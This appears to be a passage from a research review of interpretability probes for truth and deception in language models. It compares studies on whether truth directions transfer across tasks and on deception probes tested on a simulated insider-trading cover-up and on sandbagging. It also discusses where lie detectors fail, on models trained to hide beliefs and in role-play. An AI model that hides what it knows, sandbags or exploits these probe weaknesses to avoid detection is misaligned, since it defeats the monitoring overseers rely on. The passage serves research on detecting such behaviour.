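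*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial challenge to Yu and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing the most probable text was right only 29% to 40% of the time. A direction calculated from 50 labelled questions was right 72% to 81% of the time, so it can't simply have followed text probability. But Yu and colleagues instead measured the model's preference when it chooses between lettered options, and their probes beat text probability too. We'd need those option preferences for TruthfulQA to see whether the direction did more than follow them.

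The transfer results are harder to reconcile with a single direction for all questions. Armstrong and colleagues found that, in most of their models, the direction from science questions was nearly perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA questions. The science direction improved answers on most other factual tests but lowered accuracy on a sentence-completion test by 11 to 27 percentage points. If answer preferences share a direction, they seem to do so only within one kind of task.

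### Choosing what a deception probe can use

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether a better choice of directions could make a probe transfer. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it responded honestly or deceptively in role-play scenarios, and tested probes on three other datasets. Two involve a simulated trader who hides the use of insider information, and the third involves sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability.

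They first found the 100 directions along which the role-play activity varied most. Probes fitted to the new datasets worked well within these directions, so the information was available there. A probe fitted to role-play data used it less well:

| Probe | Trader's report (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to role-play, all activity | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Fitted to role-play, 19 directions chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
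| Fitted to role-play, about 15 directions chosen using the new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Fitted to the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the other trader dataset, the ordinary role-play probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

For the third row of the table, the researchers added directions one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the score on the new dataset. They conclude that a small transferable subspace exists. But the search alone could produce part of the gain. Suppose 40 of the directions carry some information about deception in the new data, and the role-play probe's weights point the right way on about half of them by chance. A search that uses the new labels can pick out that half even if the two datasets share no concept of deception. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much it can improve the score through chance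 agreement.

The 19 directions in the second row are better evidence, because the researchers chose them without the new labels. A language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values on each direction, described the contrast, and rated how well that contrast would generalise. The chosen directions also transferred better than the 19 directions with the most variance and the 81 left over. The directions with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activity, which suggests that the probe relied mostly on features specific to the role-play data.

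The descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided search on the trader's report, but only 25% on sandbagging. The study covers one model, one layer and one source dataset. It also didn't remove the chosen directions to see whether the model's deception depended on them. The directions might contribute only to the probe's output, not to the deception, like the features that Palit and colleagues traced for toxicity.

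### Comparing the controls

These studies separated the named concept from different alternatives:

| Study | What the researchers separated | Did they test the effect on the model's output? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and Tegmark | Truth from topic, sentence form and text probability | Yes, by editing activity |
| Poulis and colleagues | Truth from association, at every layer | No |
| *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* | The rule from the word shown | Yes, by retraining models |
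| Yu and colleagues | Correctness from the model's preferred answer | Yes, by adding a direction |
| Yoo and Skapars | Deception from features of one dataset | No |

The results on truth conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model could represent association in its early layers and which statements it would label correct in its middle layers. The negation tests would then find a truth direction that transfers, and the answer-basin tests would find that this direction follows the model's preference. Marks and Tegmark ruled out text probability as the explanation, but that is compatible with this account, because a model can assign a false sentence a high probability as text and still label it false when asked.

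A stronger test needs cases where a model's answers differ from what it takes to be true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and checked for those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Probes did better with more capable models on ordinary prompted lies, but every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on the specially trained models.

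Role-play is another such case. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Bürger was one of the researchers, and the result gives reason to doubt that his 94% accuracy from 2024 would extend to any setting. A probe that followed the model's preferred answer would fail here because the character changes that preference, but a probe that had learned some other cue would fail too.

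None of the studies in the table followed a direction through a model's original training. The layer-by-layer results show how a finished model processes a sentence, and the rule-learning study compares models only before and after extra training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) did follow a direction through training, but in a toy model with one layer. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps and only later began to separate true from false statements along a direction.

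In their data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, so telling true from false helped the model predict what came next. If large models learn truth in the same way, their truth directions may partly reflect whether the surrounding text is reliable. That could help explain why probes fail when a model plays a conspiracy theorist, though nobody has tested this link.
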